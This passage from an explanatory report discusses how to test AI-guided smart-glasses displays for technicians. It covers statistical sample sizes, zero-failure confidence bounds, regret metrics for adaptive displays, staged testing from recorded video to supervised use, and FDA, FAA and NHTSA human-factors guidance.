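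This means that each participant provides a single yes or no. Suppose the team wants to distinguish a display with which 40% of people notice the leak from one with which 70% do. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.4 and 0.7, n is 42, so five groups need 210 people.

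Those 210 people would complete 8,400 jobs, which is plenty for the other measures, but they would give only 210 answers about the leak. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 40% versus 55%, would take about 173 people per group. If the team compares the plain arrow with each of the other four conditions, it should use a stricter significance level, such as 1.25%, to keep the overall risk of a false finding near 5%. That raises the original 42 people per group to about 60.

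Afterwards, each participant should look at the same leak with no other task. If many people still miss it, the leak was too hard to see. Participants also have to keep the leak secret, which is difficult if they all work at the same plant.

### Three hundred jobs without a mistake

A wrong valve may be a rare event in normal use, and a clean test record says less about rare events than people might expect. If the true rate of wrong actions is p, the chance of 300 independent jobs without one is

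(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

A system that fails in 1% of jobs has about a 4.9% chance of completing 300 jobs without a failure. A record of 300 jobs without a failure therefore only just rules out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, and the true rate could still be slightly lower, such as 0.9%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after a record with no failures is three divided by the number of trials, so supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 jobs would take about 30,000 jobs without a failure.

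The trials also have to be independent. If 15 technicians do 20 jobs each, a careful person's 20 jobs say little about a careless colleague. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the formula used earlier for repeated video frames makes the 300 jobs worth about

300 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 63

independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 1% to nearly 5%.

A less demanding approach is to estimate separately how often the assistant is confidently wrong and how often people follow it when it is. Suppose recorded video shows that the assistant is confidently wrong on one job in 1,000, and participants in the mock plant room follow 30% of confidently wrong arrows. The combined rate is 3 in 10,000. Showing directly that the rate is that low would take about 10,000 jobs without a failure. But the 30% comes from participants who saw a mistake in every fifth job, and people who rarely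 see mistakes might follow wrong arrows more often. If they did so as often as the students in the toy-block experiment (87%), the combined rate would be nearly 9 in 10,000.

### Testing the display as conditions change

The five-group experiment tests fixed displays in one room on one day, but an AI-driven display changes what it shows as the wearer moves, the light fades or the tracking fails. Janaka and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore test such displays over a sequence of situations and always measure the main task together with the task on the display.

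GlassMessaging, a system for sending messages from a headset, made messaging 40% faster, but errors on the physical task people were doing at the same time rose from 0.9% to 3.4%. A report on messaging alone would not show this increase.

In their method, researchers test several fixed settings and plot each as a point on a graph, with performance on the main task on one axis and performance on the display task on the other. The outer edge of the points is the best attainable trade-off. For the technician, the settings could be confidence thresholds of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 for showing an arrow. The main task could be choosing the right action and spotting hazards, and the display task could be responding quickly to guidance.

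The researchers then test the adaptive display and measure how far it falls from that edge at N points in the session:

average regret = (1/N) Σ distance(observed performance, best attainable performance).

They first rescale both kinds of performance to run from 0 to 1. During the session, they make a scripted change, such as a growing crowd or a loss of tracking. In the plant room, they could cut the tracking halfway through and record how quickly the arrow disappears and whether people keep following it until then.

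Janaka and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary system that manages messages for someone walking along a corridor with obstacles. While the corridor is quiet, the system's regret, meaning its distance from the best trade-off, is 0.04. When the corridor fills up, the system takes about 40 seconds to adapt, and its regret is 0.14. The average is 0.09, and the separate figures show that the slow adaptation is the problem.

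The example does not give enough numbers to check the 0.14. In the crowded corridor, showing every message immediately leads to 86% of obstacles detected and 2.9 messages handled per minute, while holding messages until the person stops leads to 96% and 0.9. Linear interpolation between those results gives 2.1 messages per minute at 90% detection. The adaptive system does better, with 2.6 messages per minute at 90% detection, so its shortfall must come from a comparison with two other settings, for which the paper gives no results. An adaptive system could also do better than every fixed setting, and the formula as written would count that as regret too, because a distance is never negative.

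Average regret can also hide a large failure at a single point. If a display matches the best trade-off at 19 points but is 0.8 away from it at the twentieth, its average regret is only 0.04. Studies should therefore report the worst point alongside the average. Janaka and colleagues warn that the result depends on how researchers rescale the two tasks, so comparing regret across very different tasks is risky.

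For displays where trust matters, they would follow people over at least three sessions and introduce a deliberate error. In the imaginary example, people override the system 5% of the time at first, 21% after the error and 9% by the end of the third session. In the technician's version, testers could track how often people check the tag before and after a wrong arrow. The surprise leak should then come at the end of the last session, when people have got used to the arrow.

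All of this is a proposal and has not been validated as a benchmark. Janaka and colleagues call their set of four test scenarios a first draft, and their worked example contains no experimental data. The paired measurements and scripted changes are useful even if researchers never agree on a single regret score.

### Scripted mistakes and live ones

Scripted mistakes let a team give every group the same errors and know exactly when they occur. A live model's mistakes are more realistic but much harder to compare. If a live assistant is wrong on 2% of tasks, 42 people doing 40 tasks each would see about 34 mistakes, which is fewer than one per person on average, and they might see none of a particular kind.

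Mistakes made by a live system also have patterns, which people try to work out. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), people with low vision used a phone app outdoors that highlighted objects. They noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see, and five participants formed theories about the causes. Two deselected some objects because they thought the app was more accurate with fewer selected. Another thought it was more accurate after she switched from solid highlights to outlines, which didn't cover the objects, but the switch may have changed only what she could see and not the app's accuracy.

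If scripted mistakes occur at random, participants cannot learn that the assistant fails in steam, or form a false theory about when it fails. The team could instead run the real model on video from the plant, collect its mistakes and script those, keeping the steam or glare that caused them. A final block with the live model would show whether people behave the same way when the errors are unscripted.

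### Novices and experts

Liu and colleagues recruited participants aged 18 to 28 from a university. Students are easy to recruit, but they may respond differently from experienced technicians. A technician may hear from the pump that the advice is wrong, which a novice would miss, or may be so used to a routine that they stop reading tags. A test with students can therefore show that an outline is confusing, but it cannot establish how often technicians would close the wrong valve.

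Testing whether a display helps experts more than novices takes more than a few people from each group, because it compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. For example, testing whether drawing the AI's doubt on the display improves noticing by 30 percentage points more for experts than for novices takes about 85 novices and 85 experts for each display. Few teams could find that many experts. It is more realistic to test the displays on each group separately, report both results and avoid claiming that one group benefits more unless the difference is very large.

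### From recorded video to a working plant

In their survey of smart glasses, Zhang and colleagues describe a series of tests that includes replaying data from the device, deliberately introducing faults, testing complete tasks and studying long-term use. They also list failures that they consider unacceptable, such as high-risk guidance that arrives after its evidence has expired without any visible warning. For the technician's glasses, the stages could look like this:

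| Stage | What the team does | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | runs the assistant on footage from the plant, with the original timing | an arrow remains after its evidence has expired, or doubtful readings are wrong no more often than confident ones |
| Mock plant room | runs the five-group experiment, then cuts the tracking and the network | people take more wrong actions than the unaided group, or the results cannot rule out a serious loss of noticing |
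| Supervised use | sends technicians on real jobs with a colleague who can stop them | the colleague has to prevent a dangerous action that the display encouraged, or the team cannot reconstruct why the arrow appeared |

Recorded video is a cheap way to test thousands of tags, but the people in it can't respond to the display by leaning closer or ignoring a bad instruction. The mock plant room shows how people react, though their mistakes there have no real consequences. Supervised use adds the heat, noise and interruptions of actual work, but a colleague's presence may make technicians more careful, or less careful if they expect the colleague to catch mistakes.

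The team should set the limits before seeing any results, and "no significant difference" is not good enough. With 42 people per group and about 55% noticing the leak in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −21 to +21 percentage points, so the display could still be making a fifth of its users miss the leak. If the display does no harm, showing that it lowers the share who notice by less than 10 points would take about 300 people per group, using a one-sided 5% level and 80% power.

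Each result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the device, firmware, model, region and service settings, because a change in any of them can alter what the system does. When a cloud provider replaces the model, the team should at least repeat the video stage. If the new model makes different kinds of mistakes, the team should test those mistakes with people again.

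### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on testing how people use medical devices recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a device for both novices and experts could need 30. It says manufacturers should normally exclude their own employees and, because people forget, leave some time between training and testing. The test should include rare situations where a mistake could cause serious harm, and simulated use should come before actual use.

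The figure of 15 comes partly from a 2003 study of computer software, in which samples of 15 people found at least 90% of the known usability problems. The figure was not meant to establish an error rate. If none of 15 people makes a particular mistake, the true rate could still be about 18%. The guidance describes the test as mainly qualitative. Observers record mistakes and "close calls", then interview participants about the causes. FDA does not accept serious errors that persist in the test unless the manufacturer shows that reducing them further is impossible or impractical and that the benefits outweigh the risk. Promising more training is not enough without evidence that the training works.

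FDA reissued this guidance in August 2026 as *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), after saying it planned only minor updates. A companion document covers what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell a device. The official notice, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), states that this guidance is not binding.

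Since August 1, the companion guidance has divided applications into three categories, and only those in the third need a full report with test results. For devices with critical tasks, the category depends on how long people have used similar interfaces, how complex the interface is and how well existing safeguards work, according to *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions* (Lenz, 2026). Lenz advises companies to have their results ready even when a full report isn't required, because FDA reviewers often ask for them.

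These rules matter for a growing number of overlays. The consultancy Exponent (2026) reports that FDA's list of medical devices that use augmented or virtual reality grew from 39 entries to 104 in the three years to December 2025. The companion guidance includes an example of a modified surgical navigation system, according to RAPS's *FDA provides additional examples clarity in human factors guidance*.

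A new algorithm can change how people use an overlaid assistant, even if the display looks exactly the same. People may check a more accurate arrow less, and a new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. One of FDA's examples therefore fits these assistants badly. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a July FDA town hall, officials describe software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but leaves the interface alone, it only has to submit a conclusion and a short summary. The officials add that the categories affect only what a company submits, not the standard of its testing.

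The FDA's guidance covers only medical devices, not cockpits, cars or a technician's glasses. For airliners, the FAA adopted a rule in 2013 requiring that trained crews be able to use equipment safely for all its intended tasks and that the equipment help them manage foreseeable errors. The rule sets no minimum rate for noticing unexpected events. For cars, the US road-safety agency NHTSA published voluntary guidelines the same year, which limit how long a task may take a driver's eyes off the road. A driver reading a HUD is still facing the road, so a test based on glances away from the road could pass an overlay that takes up nearly all of the driver's attention.
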